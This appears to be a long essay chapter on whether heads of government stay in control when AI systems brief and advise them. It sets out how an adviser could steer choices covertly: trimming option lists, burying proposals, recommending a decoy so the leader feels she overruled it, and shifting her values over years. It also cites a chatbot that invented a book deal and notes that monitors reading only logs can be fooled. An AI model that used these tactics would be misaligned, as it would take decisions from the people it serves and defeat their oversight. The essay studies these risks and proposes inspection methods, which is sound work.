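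*Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* proposes testing whether staff can run an organisation's core operations safely without AI tools, much as pilots must be able to fly by hand when the automation fails. It distinguishes real fallback, which has explicit triggers for returning control to humans, from merely writing in a manual that humans are in control. A cabinet could learn a good deal about which kind it has by governing without its usual AI systems for a few days. The test would be less convincing if ministers knew the date in advance and used AI to prepare their answers.

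In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo predicts, without much confidence, that powerful organisations will trust AI systems too early but let them make decisions too late, keeping a human in the loop who mostly slows things down. If he is right, preserving human skill will lead to more mistakes. For example, if a ministry's system gets 95% of decisions right and its staff get 80%, reserving 100 of the ministry's 1,000 yearly decisions for staff to stay in practice would lead to about 15 more mistakes a year than leaving everything to the system.

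## How an adviser can decide through information, options and persuasion

Skilled staff and the practical ability to refuse protect a leader only when there is something she wants to refuse. Dahl's test relies on decisions where the leader's preferences differ from the AI system's, but an adviser that controls what she reads can make such decisions very rare.

### Keeping matters off the agenda and shaping what people want

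In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people have power if they can keep a dispute from starting, as well as if they win one in the open. Their example is a professor who dislikes a university policy and resolves to attack it at the next faculty meeting, but says nothing there because he fears looking disloyal or finding himself alone. A researcher who relied on the minutes would find no disagreement and conclude that everyone was content.

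An AI system that prepares a president's papers can have the same effect without frightening anyone. If its summaries leave out every proposal to negotiate with a rival state, she will choose between sanctions and a blockade without anyone overruling her.

When someone keeps a matter off the agenda, there is usually evidence, because somebody still holds the grievance or the proposal. The professor could tell an interviewer what he had meant to say, and a diplomat still has the memo that never reached the president. Such evidence is a reply to Dahl's defenders, who asked how anyone could study events that did not happen.

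Steven Lukes thought this was still too narrow. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he argued that the most effective way to prevent a conflict is to shape what people want, so that they never have a grievance. He drew on Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law to control smoke in 1949, but Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, did not pass one until 1962. Crenson found that the company did little openly to resist a law. Its reputation for power was enough to discourage people from raising the subject.

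Lukes has to claim that people would have wanted something else if they had been free to form their own views. Critics object that this allows a researcher to overrule what people say about themselves. The claim is plausible in Gary, since hardly anyone wants to breathe poisonous air, but we can't make a similar assumption about a president's views on trade or war. If she sincerely prefers a blockade, an outsider can't call the preference planted just because he disagrees with it.

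Either method would leave her with a perfect score on Dahl's test. Suppose she openly disagrees with her AI system 30 times in a year and gets her way every time. If the system dropped a peace proposal from her papers, those 30 disagreements wouldn't include it, because she never formed a view on it. If two years of briefings convinced her that the rival respects only force, they wouldn't include her decision to send warships either, because by then she and the system agreed.

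### Twelve options and a list of three

Control of the options is the easiest of these methods to work out exactly. Suppose a border clash leaves the president with twelve possible responses. She would rank all twelve if she had time, but she doesn't, so the AI system sends her three and she picks the one she likes best.

If the system favours the response she would rank fourth, it can list that one with her seventh and ninth choices, and she will pick the fourth. The same method works for any of her top ten choices, but not for the last two, because the list must include two options she likes less. Of the 220 possible lists of three from the twelve options, her first choice would win on 55, her fifth on 21 and her tenth on one.

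The system only needs to find two options that she likes less than the one it favours, which doesn't require knowing her whole ranking. If it has a 90% chance of being right about each, and its errors are independent, it succeeds 81% of the time.

The adviser can even get the decision it wants when its recommendation is rejected. Suppose it wants the president to choose the tenth option, lists it with the eleventh and twelfth, and recommends the eleventh. She sees that the tenth is better, rejects the recommendation and feels that she has asserted herself. Dahl's test would count this as a disagreement that she won.

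Longer lists give her limited protection. If the system has to show six of the twelve options, it can still steer her to her seventh choice by showing the six she likes least. An option she learns about elsewhere helps more. If an old colleague has told her about the response she would rank third, the system can't steer her to anything she ranks lower, because she can always choose that one. She gets this protection without knowing all twelve options, as long as she has a source that the system doesn't control.

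A poor list is weak evidence that anyone meant to steer her. Every adviser has to leave some options out, and a list drawn at random would include her favourite only a quarter of the time. On average, the best option on a random list would be slightly worse than her third choice. A verifier would have stronger evidence if she regularly ended up with her eighth or ninth choice, but somebody would have to reconstruct the options she never saw to find that out.

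### The Chancellor Trap

Rulers depended on other people's summaries long before computers. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) looks for precedents in imperial China, where emperors had the final say but could not read everything or see conditions across a vast territory. Niu separates the right to decide from the capacity to process information, and argues that this capacity can pass to whoever handles the paperwork while the emperor keeps the right to decide. Niu locates the power of these officials in reporting, routing and drafting.

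In the third century BC, Zhao Gao, chancellor of the Qin dynasty, brought a deer before the Second Emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him what it was. Some kept quiet, some agreed that it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had called it a deer. Although he had deceived nobody about the animal, he had shown every official that they could be punished for telling the truth, and after that the emperor could not rely on their reports.

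Niu compares this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so models learn to be agreeable if raters prefer agreeable answers. The comparison is loose, because Zhao Gao made officials repeat his own view, whereas a sycophantic model repeats the president's. She would be badly informed, but the system's advice would follow her own opinions.

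Routing information is closer to the problem of subordination. After the eighth-century An Lushan rebellion, the Tang emperors wanted military orders to travel faster than the civil service could carry them, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs came to choose which reports the emperor saw first. As Niu points out, they did not need to forge anything. If news of a famine arrived after the emperor had approved a campaign, it could not affect his decision.

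Many AI systems answer a question by first searching a store of documents. The software converts the question and each document into lists of numbers, measures how close they are, and gives the language model only the few documents closest to the question. A report that describes a problem in unfamiliar terms may be left out, and the reader has no sign that it exists. Niu proposes that such systems record what they found, what they left out, and why.

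Executives of AI companies already depend on a queue of this kind. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic supervises the AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that do much of its research. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of the agents' work each week. Software filters and summarises the flags, and people then read about 50 of the records. An executive who asks whether the agents are behaving well therefore gets an answer based on about one in 2,000 of the flagged records, selected partly by AI systems.

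Niu gives an example of drafting from the Ming dynasty. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of prime minister to keep all executive power for himself, and then had more documents than he could handle. The court created a Grand Secretariat, whose members attached a slip with a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could approve the slip in red ink or write his own reply. Approving a slip took one brush stroke, but to reject it he had to work through the question from the beginning. According to the official history that Niu quotes, emperors approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

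The history illustrates how people can gain power by handling an emperor's paperwork, but it can't show how often that happens. Niu chose the three dynasties because each displays one mechanism clearly, and didn't look for courts where the same arrangements left the emperor in charge. The quotations also come from histories by scholars working under later dynasties, who had reasons to blame an earlier dynasty's fall on scheming courtiers.

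One of Niu's modern examples is Australia's Robodebt scheme. Software compared people's welfare payments with their tax records and generated demands for money that many of them did not owe. Officials presumed the calculations were right and left recipients to prove otherwise, which few could do. Niu argues that this kept Cabinet from learning of the harm until its scale forced a royal commission.

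Robodebt supports the point about complaints, but it is weak evidence about AI advisers because the software did arithmetic and recommended nothing to ministers. It does include a clear case of people shaping a decision by leaving out information. The royal commission reported in 2023 that the proposal that went to Cabinet had left out departmental advice that the scheme needed new legislation.

Niu also tests whether countries that put more services online have fewer publicly recorded AI failures, as they should if digital administration absorbs failures before the public hears of them. The test covers ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. Niu takes the failures from the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on press reports, and measures digital services with a United Nations index from 0 to 1. A rise of 0.1 in a country's score was associated with a drop of about ten percentage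 points in the chance that the database recorded any failure there the next year.

This result rests on 80 observations and misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A second method reached the threshold, but with only six of the countries and 48 observations. More importantly, as Niu acknowledges, fewer recorded failures could mean that fewer occurred or that some were hidden. The data also do not measure who makes decisions inside a government. The article offers a plausible account of how an adviser could gain control without any formal change, but evidence that AI advice has this effect on people has to come from experiments.

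### Experiments on following AI advice

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, in which 1,372 participants made a total of 9,593 attempts at problems. The problems were adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

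Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot and did so on more than half of the problems. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer on some problems and a wrong one on others. In the first experiment, participants with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than those working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. People who consulted it also felt more confident, even after it had misled them.

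Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one task and keeps control of the reasoning. The fall in accuracy is their best evidence, because people who gave wrong answers they would otherwise have avoided had probably not checked what the chatbot told them. A rise could have come from people who read the chatbot's reasoning and understood it.

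The second experiment added time pressure, and the third paid participants for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they had been right. A faulty chatbot still lowered accuracy in both. Participants deferred to the chatbot more if they trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence, or enjoyed hard thinking less.

The term may make the participants sound more foolish than they were. If a chatbot raises accuracy by 25 points when it is right and lowers it by 15 when it is wrong, having it available raises average accuracy as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time. Most people find commercial chatbots right much more often than that. Wharton Executive Education (2026), writing for managers, says that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Puzzles with a hidden trick can't establish that, but they show that many people don't check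 an answer even when they could work it out themselves.

A head of government rarely faces a problem with one right answer. An experiment by three Anthropic researchers, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin, comes closer to her situation because it tested professionals on choices about which reasonable people differ. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* dates the experiment's publication to 27 October 2026, the day before the letter from Raskin and Garcia.

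According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, researchers recruited 61 analysts experienced in working out causes from data. Fifty used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and eleven chose to work without it. All were asked to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand an advice programme for its members. In their analysis, they made four choices of method, such as whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. Each choice had two defensible options, and the option chosen affected how successful the programme looked.

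A coin flip determined which answer the AI agent would favour for each choice. Without telling the analysts, the researchers instructed the agents to argue for that answer, but not to distort the data, and to give it up if the evidence went against it.

The analysts chose the answer their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate for each choice, ranging from 81% (which farms to include) to 92% (how to measure productivity). Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for its answer. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed.

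Nobody can observe what Trump would have done without Grok's reply, and Dahl could not solve this kind of problem. The coin flip solved it for the researchers, who could compare analysts whose agents favoured opposite answers. On average, analysts had an 86% chance of adopting an answer if their agent favoured it and a 14% chance if their agent favoured the alternative, so M, Dahl's measure of power, was about 0.72.

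Many analysts did not notice the agent's influence on them. Mediafax reports that 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one explanation of their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. Of those who answered a questionnaire afterwards, 52% thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Obozrevatel adds that the agent had swayed this group about as much as it had swayed those who gave it the leading role. A leader's sincere statement that she made up her own mind is therefore poor evidence that she did.

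The agents had less effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to every farm, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured something else. By then the analysts had numerical results and a threshold to compare them with, which left less room for argument, but the earlier choices had helped to produce those results. A president who judges a policy strictly by its projected cost may not know that someone chose earlier how to count that cost.

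The researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences to make the influence measurable, and they used a single task, so everyday influence could be much weaker. Because either answer was defensible, an analyst who gave way had not made a mistake, and may have cared little which one the cooperative used. The study also had no comparison group in which a human colleague argued equally hard for a randomly chosen answer, so some of the 60% might have yielded to any confident expert.

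The analysts who used the agent also finished faster, in a median of 65 minutes against 90 for those without it, and fewer of them made serious errors of method (three of 50, against six of 11). The agent may not explain these differences, because the analysts chose whether to use it, and those who worked without it had less experience on average. If it does, a government would have good reason to want such help despite the hidden preferences that come with it.

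### Persuasion and long conversations

An AI adviser might also change minds simply by arguing better than anyone else in the discussion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Talking a stranger into a donation is easier than changing a president's policy, but the result still bears on what a leader can infer from being convinced. Suppose a system could persuade her of 90% of the true claims it argued for and 80% of the false ones. If she initially gave a claim a 50% chance of being true, being persuaded should raise her estimate only to about 53%. The better an adviser is at arguing for any claim, true or false, the less she learns from being persuaded, so she would learn more from a less skilled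 diplomat who can convince her only when he is right.

Laboratory sessions last an hour or so, but a leader may consult the same system for years. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use instead in *Who's in Charge?*, an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could leave a user with a distorted picture of reality, value judgements that weren't really the user's own, or a plan that went against the user's values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and were more common on personal subjects such as relationships. Some users apparently sent messages exactly as Claude had written them.

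At a rate of one in 1,000, a leader who held ten conversations a day would have three or four severe ones a year. That figure is only a rough guide, because the study measured the potential for harm, not actual harm, and covered ordinary users, who do not ask about wars. It is more useful to a verifier that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. A leader's satisfaction with her adviser system, like Trump's admiration for Grok, therefore does not show that the relationship is healthy.

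### What these results show about leaders

None of these experiments tested how a head of government or a serving commander responds to an AI adviser. The nearest evidence comes from civil servants. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people were more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. Their participants included 1,345 Dutch civil servants, and they found no greater deference to the algorithm.

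That is somewhat reassuring, but it shows only that the officials treated the algorithm much as they treated an expert. They also had unusual reason to be careful, because they took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag suspected benefit fraud and ruined innocent families. And the algorithm gave them only a prediction, whereas a language model can also respond to objections.

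Evidence from other professions suggests that leaders' experience, including their experience of being lobbied, offers limited protection against an adviser's influence. In a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, described by the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, the six most skilled became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. In another study, estate agents and students valued houses whose asking prices researchers had manipulated. The prices influenced the agents' valuations as much as the students', but the students admitted it and the agents mostly denied it.

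Warnings don't always help either. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, describes a Volvo experiment in which almost 30% of people let a partly self-driving car drive them into an object on the road. About 70% did not, and we can't tell from such an average which group a particular president would belong to.

A leader's staff are a stronger reason to doubt that these results apply. The analysts faced the agent alone, whereas a minister may have five economists who each begin by disagreeing with the system. If each has a 60% chance of giving way, as the analysts did, and they respond independently, the chance that all five give way is about 8%. If all five used the same system and tended to find the same arguments convincing, that chance could be as high as 60%.

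Rivals help in a way that staff can't, because they gain from finding flaws. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American court case, a lawyer filed a brief that cited precedents ChatGPT had invented. The opposing lawyers looked for the cases and couldn't find them. Opposition parties, newspapers and foreign governments check a leader's arguments in the same way, and they also propose options that no adviser listed. Lee's opponents took about a day to show that Gemini would also give answers that suited them.

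Rivals can examine only what they know about. A president who plans a secret raid can't debate it with the opposition or read about its risks in the newspapers, and he will usually limit the number of officials who know. So when a president is deciding whether to use force, secrecy puts him closest to the position of an analyst alone with an agent. The experiments are a better guide to a decision like the capture of Maduro than to a budget that parliament will debate for months.

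Leaders also differ from the participants in having long-held convictions, which should make them harder to persuade. An analyst who had never thought about how to measure a farm's productivity gave up little by accepting the agent's answer, whereas a politician who has campaigned against nuclear power for 20 years would give up a great deal by changing her mind. An adviser is unlikely to reverse such a conviction in an afternoon, but one that talks to her every day for years might change it gradually.

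### A leader whose values have changed

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a man in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts as a security guard and wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, then claimed to have negotiated a contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and a 30% royalty. It gave him a real address to meet an agent and sign, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou to demand an explanation.

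The chatbot had changed the man's hopes as well as his beliefs, and he found out because he could check whether a meeting took place. A change in values can't be checked that way. A president could take office determined to avoid war and protect privacy, then discuss her papers with an AI system every morning for five years. The system might never lie to her or hide an option, but still spend slightly more time on the attacks that surveillance prevented than on the abuses it allowed, and slightly more on wars that began because a country looked weak. By the sixth year, she could sincerely put security first.

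She could now rank all twelve responses to the border clash without help and choose the one she liked best. She might even overrule the system when it seemed too cautious. Philosophers disagree about whether she would still be governing herself, because they disagree about whether autonomy depends on how a person's values arose.

Harry Frankfurt thought that a desire can be a person's own whatever caused it. In his account, people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving, in which case the craving governs him against his will. Someone acts freely when she is moved by a desire she wants to be moved by. On this view, if the president examines her concern for security and wholeheartedly endorses it, the concern is her own, regardless of its cause.

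There is a strong case for Frankfurt's view. People don't choose the parents, schools and accidents that form their first values, so if values with outside causes weren't a person's own, nobody would have values of their own. The view also lets a verifier take a leader at her word. If verifiers could dismiss her convictions because of their origin, her enemies could dismiss any conviction they disliked on the same grounds.

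Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) gives the best-known case on the other side. Ann, a philosopher, has freely built her life around her work. Her colleague Beth is just as gifted but has other interests. The dean, who wants more publications, has Beth brainwashed overnight into holding Ann's values, which she now endorses as wholeheartedly as Ann does. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous in living by those values and Beth isn't. Since they are now alike in the relevant ways, the difference must lie in their pasts.

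John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), proposed a test for desires with this kind of history. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it, provided she can reflect on it without self-deception. To apply this test to the president, someone could show her five years of briefings, with a note of what each one stressed, and ask whether she minded.

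It is unclear which version of her should answer. In her sixth year, the president may look at the record and feel grateful for her education, but the same briefings shaped the judgement she is using. She would probably have objected in her first year, but people would often have resisted changes that improved them. A man brought up to think that women shouldn't vote might have avoided the conversations that later changed his mind. Ji draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who argues that people often work towards a value before they fully understand it. If Callard is right, we can't reject a person's later values just because her earlier values opposed them.

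Frankfurt's defenders can also say that people may be disturbed by the wrong the dean did to Beth, rather than by any lack of autonomy in how she lives now. If she lived happily by her new values for 30 years, it would seem odd to still treat her choices as the dean's.

The president resembles Ann in that she heard reasons and thought about them, but she also resembles Beth, because somebody else could adjust the process that targeted her. The Anthropic experiment suggests a way to tell which resemblance matters more, which is to ask whether she would now hold the opposite values if the system had stressed the opposite evidence. The analysts in the experiment mostly adopted whichever answer a coin flip had selected, although each could give reasons for it. If a different setting at the developer would have made the president a pacifist, the merits of the case did not determine what she believes,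 however carefully she considered them.

Frankfurt's side can again reply that patriots have values of their own, even though they would have learnt different loyalties if they had been born across a border. Mele's side can answer that a birthplace has no purpose and exposes people to many conflicting influences, whereas a single adviser can press in one direction for years. If so, the variety of a leader's influences matters more than their origin, and the objection applies equally to a president who has listened to one human friend for 20 years.

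The definition of subordination leans towards the historical view, because under it a leader is subordinate if she cannot decide otherwise for reasons the systems did not supply. Her diplomats may still give her independent facts, but she now weighs them by standards the system gave her. A follower of Frankfurt could accept that she is subordinate in this sense and still consider her autonomous and fully responsible for any war she starts. Her voters, who elected her to avoid a war, would have the same complaint against her as against any president who changes her mind in office. If the developer had chosen what the briefings stressed, they would also have a complaint against the developer.

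## Tests an inspector with access could run

A president whose briefings have gradually changed her priorities may sincerely believe that nobody has influenced her, so an inspector who only asks her will learn little. The inspector can learn more if the president opens her records, answers questions in private and agrees to tests without knowing their details. She might do this to refute an accusation, or because the legislature made it a condition of paying for her office's AI systems.

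Even an inspector with access may get only partial cooperation. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive independent assessment of a leading AI company so far, redactions hid most of the decisive evidence and one planned check was dropped midway. An inspector should therefore publish the agreed scope before starting and report anything the leader's office later withdraws.

### Choosing the decisions to inspect

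No leader controls everything she signs, so the inspector has to name a class of decisions, such as the use of force or senior appointments. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies likewise start by listing the decisions they reserve for humans. Their examples include approving a costly training run, releasing a model, shutting down AI agents and weakening oversight of those agents. Anthropic has said it is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which.

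A government's list should also cover decisions about the AI systems themselves. If a president decides on every war but lets software choose which model briefs her and who may edit that model's instructions, she has given up decisions that affect all the others. Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to describe every case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision anyway. In a government, that would include any case where software carried out its default after a deadline passed.

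### Complete records of prompts and outputs

The inspector needs a record of the leader's questions and the replies, the company's standing instructions, the model version, the documents the software retrieved or passed over, and the times at which the leader opened and approved each paper. The inspector needs the same records for the systems her staff use, such as the chatbot behind the report on the Chinese ship.

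Existing rules require less than this. According to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, the US National Archives has told agencies to keep records of their AI use and its results if they rely on them in decisions, use them in official business or build them into an agency system. But each agency decides for itself when a use goes beyond personal convenience. An official who asks a chatbot to shorten a memo might call that convenience, even if the chatbot cut the only paragraph that argued against the policy. A separate law, the one at issue in the dispute over Trump's Grok sessions, covers a president's papers.

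With a complete record, an inspector could identify a leader who approves papers without opening them. The inspector could also see who first raised an option, and whether the system ever listed the alternatives.

But records alone can't establish that she is in control. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the reason formally, for a monitor that reads only an AI system's internal record and has to certify that the system has kept to its goal. If the system could leave exactly the same record whether it kept to its goal or drifted from it, the monitor must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. The paper gives the everyday example of a scientific reference, which looks the same on the page whether or not the cited work exists, so a reader has to search the literature to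 find out.

The theorem is about AI systems, but the reasoning also applies to leaders, because a leader who agrees with an AI and one who defers to it can produce the same log. Ten auditors reading that log could not tell the two apart any better than one could. The theorem rules out certainty, but a log can still make one explanation much more likely than another. To learn more, the inspector needs evidence from outside the log, which the other five methods can provide.

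Storing the records costs little, but keeping them secret is harder, and a full account of a president's doubts would be valuable to any foreign spy. A leader who knows that an inspector will read her questions may stop asking naive ones, or may ask them on a private phone that nobody logs. Reading all the logs also takes a long time, and if inspectors used AI to summarise them, their check for AI control would itself depend on AI.

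### Writing down the leader's view first

To record the leader's prior judgement, a clerk gives her a question and the basic facts. She writes down what she would do, her main reason, how confident she is and what would change her mind. The clerk dates and seals the note before the leader sees the system's recommendation. The inspector later compares the note, the recommendation and the final decision.

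The leader doesn't have to write a note for every decision. If she makes 200 decisions a year, the clerk could pick 40 at random, and at 20 minutes a note she would spend about 13 hours a year on them. The clerk should make the selection, because a leader who chose the decisions herself could pick subjects she knew well.

The notes would expose a leader who drops her own view whenever the system disagrees, but not influence that came earlier. If the system drafted the question, it may have narrowed the possible answers, so somebody else should write it. A system that has briefed her for years may also have supplied the view she writes down. To check for this, the inspector could ask her the same ten hypothetical questions every year, starting before she first uses the system, such as how many casualties she would accept to free a hostage, or how much unemployment she would accept to bring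 down inflation. A change in her answers wouldn't show the cause, but if they stayed the same, the briefings probably hadn't altered her priorities much.

Writing a view down may also make her reluctant to abandon it, even when the system is right. Her decisions might then get worse, and she would look more independent in the sample than she usually is.

A bolder version would measure the system's influence directly. On minor questions with two defensible answers, the leader could agree to let a coin flip determine which one the system argues for. In the trial that used this method, analysts chose the answer their agent favoured 86% of the time. If the system had no influence, she would choose its answer on about 20 of 40 such questions, and on 27 or more only about 2% of the time. A score of 34 would be strong evidence of influence, but only on questions she didn't much care about, since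 few leaders would accept slanted advice on anything important.

### Seeded tests

A seeded test places a deliberately flawed recommendation among real ones to see whether the human rejects it. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI companies report the share of flawed proposals that their staff override when authorising reserved decisions. A low share would suggest that the staff were approving proposals without properly checking them.

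US regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration shows airport staff fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must analyse samples without knowing the correct results. Apollo Research, which published Pistillo and colleagues' report, has tested the automated monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures for them to find. Nobody has published an equivalent test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

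To test a president, the inspector and a few sworn officials might write a recommendation to approve a bridge contract, using a cost estimate that counts a subsidy twice. They would send it to her in the AI system's usual format. If she rejected it or sent it back, they would record how she had found the error. If she approved it, they would stop the order before it took effect and tell her.

The flaw should be one that an attentive leader could find with the time and staff she normally has, because otherwise a failure would show only that the test was hard. The inspector must also count how often she rejects sound recommendations, since a leader who rejected everything would pass the test. The inspector should also check how she found the error, because if she asked another copy of the same model, she was still depending on the system.

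Seeded tests are good at exposing deference. They can also help detect control of the agenda if the inspector removes an obvious option from a list and sees whether the leader asks for it. They are poor at exposing a change in values, because a president whose briefings have made her more warlike will judge a bridge contract as well as ever. They also contain only errors that the testers know how to make, and an AI system more capable than the testers might mislead a leader in ways they had not thought of.

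### How many seeded tests are enough

Suppose a leader would accept a share *p* of flawed recommendations in the long run. If the tests are independent, the chance that she rejects the flawed recommendation in all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10%, the chance of a perfect score on 29 tests is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. Such a score therefore supports 95% confidence that her acceptance rate is below 10%. This means that a leader with a rate of 10% or more would do so well less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance her rate is below 10%.

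To support the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the inspector needs 299 tests, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. If the leader makes a mistake, the inspector needs many more:

| Flaws the leader accepts | Tests needed to support a rate below 10% | Tests needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 299 |
| One | 46 | 473 |

Even a careful leader will often miss a perfect score. One who accepts only 2% of flaws has a 44% chance of accepting at least one in 29 tests. The inspector should decide before starting how many mistakes to allow, because extending the test after each failure until the leader passes would make the result meaningless.

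These numbers suit an office that handles thousands of similar cases, such as visa applications. If the inspector plants one in 20 recommendations, running 29 tests takes 580 recommendations, which is almost three years' work for a leader who makes 200 decisions a year. Running 299 tests would take about 30 years. The inspector could plant a larger share, but the leader would then waste much of her time on fictitious problems.

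A president may decide whether to start a war only once or twice in a career. If an inspector managed to arrange three tests and she rejected the flawed plan in each, the inspector could be 95% confident only that she would accept fewer than 63% of such plans. Adding her results on bridge contracts wouldn't help, because the calculation is valid only if the tests resemble the decisions in question. In a war, she would have less time and be more afraid, and she might know much less about the subject. Even a proven acceptance rate below 1%, which is excellent for contracts, would provide little reassurance about nuclear weapons.

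Planting a false war plan would also be dangerous. Someone would need the power to stop an order after the president had given it, and could use that power to block a real order. Officers who suspected a test might hesitate over a real attack. The testers may also disagree on what counts as a flaw. Whether a blockade is a mistake is harder to settle than whether someone counted a subsidy twice, and experts often disagree about it.

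The statistics also fail if the leader knows which recommendations are tests. If she recognises four out of five because of an odd detail or an aide's manner, only about six of the 29 tests would be informative, and a perfect score on six supports only a limit of 39%. Even if she can't identify the tests, she may read more carefully during a week when she knows they are under way. Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

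A leader may review AI recommendations more carefully when she knows she is being tested. A permanent programme of planted recommendations would partly solve this, because she would always take that much care if any recommendation could be a plant. But the inspector could rely on the result only while the programme continued, and only for the kinds of decision in which the leader had reason to expect a plant.

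### Checklists, experiments and Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses a more general version of this problem. Under it, the people who oversee a high-risk system should be able to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check human oversight of an AI system. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the overseers have had training, whether anyone has warned them about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an office that approved everything the system produced could pass. An empirical test would have the overseers monitor the system for a set time and count the errors they found and correctly overrode.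 This would give much better evidence, but it takes specialists and money, and the results may not apply elsewhere. The paper suggests that an auditor could start with the checklist and run experiments where it gives no clear answer.

An inspector could use the same sequence with a leader, starting with a checklist covering her time, staff and sources of information, then running seeded tests to see whether she used them.

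Langer and colleagues also point out that without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. A leader's office could likewise defend each flaw it accepted as a reasonable judgement, so the inspector should write down what would count as a failure before running any test.

How often to repeat the tests is an open question, and the answer might depend on updates to the system or changes of staff. Li and colleagues' formula for spacing checks on an AI agent is useful here. If each step goes right with probability at least *p*, provided that the earlier ones did, then *L* steps in a row all go right with probability at least *p*ᴸ. To keep that probability at or above a target *τ*, the gap between checks can be at most ln *τ* / ln *p* steps, rounded down. Suppose a leader who is in control this month has a 95% chance of still being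 in control next month. An inspector who wanted at least an even chance that she had stayed in control throughout would have to return within 13 months. For at least a 90% chance, the inspector would have to return within two months.

Article 14 doesn't yet apply. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Operators of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says the Annex III rules were originally due in August 2026, and attributes the delay partly to the slow development of technical standards and guidance.

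Even when Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies, it will rarely cover a head of government's use of AI. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include employment, education, law enforcement, migration, essential services and the administration of justice, and a chatbot that advises a prime minister on foreign policy doesn't obviously fall under any of them. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* notes that the act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An inspector can borrow Article 14's standard for human oversight, but will need another legal basis for examining a leader.

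### A private interview

Lawyers have long had to find out whether a person who agrees to something is acting under someone else's influence. The best-known British protocol comes from the House of Lords decision in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), which decided eight cases together. In each, a wife had offered her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his business, and later said he had used undue influence to make her sign. Undue influence means pressure or abuse of trust serious enough that her consent was not free.

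The judges laid down steps for a bank that wants to rely on a solicitor's advice to the wife:

1. The bank writes to the wife directly, explains why it wants a solicitor to advise her, and asks her to name one.
2. The bank sends the solicitor the financial facts, including the husband's debts and the terms of the new loan. If it withholds information the solicitor asks for, he should refuse to confirm anything.
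3. The solicitor meets the wife face to face, without her husband. In plain language, he explains the documents and the risk that she could lose her home.
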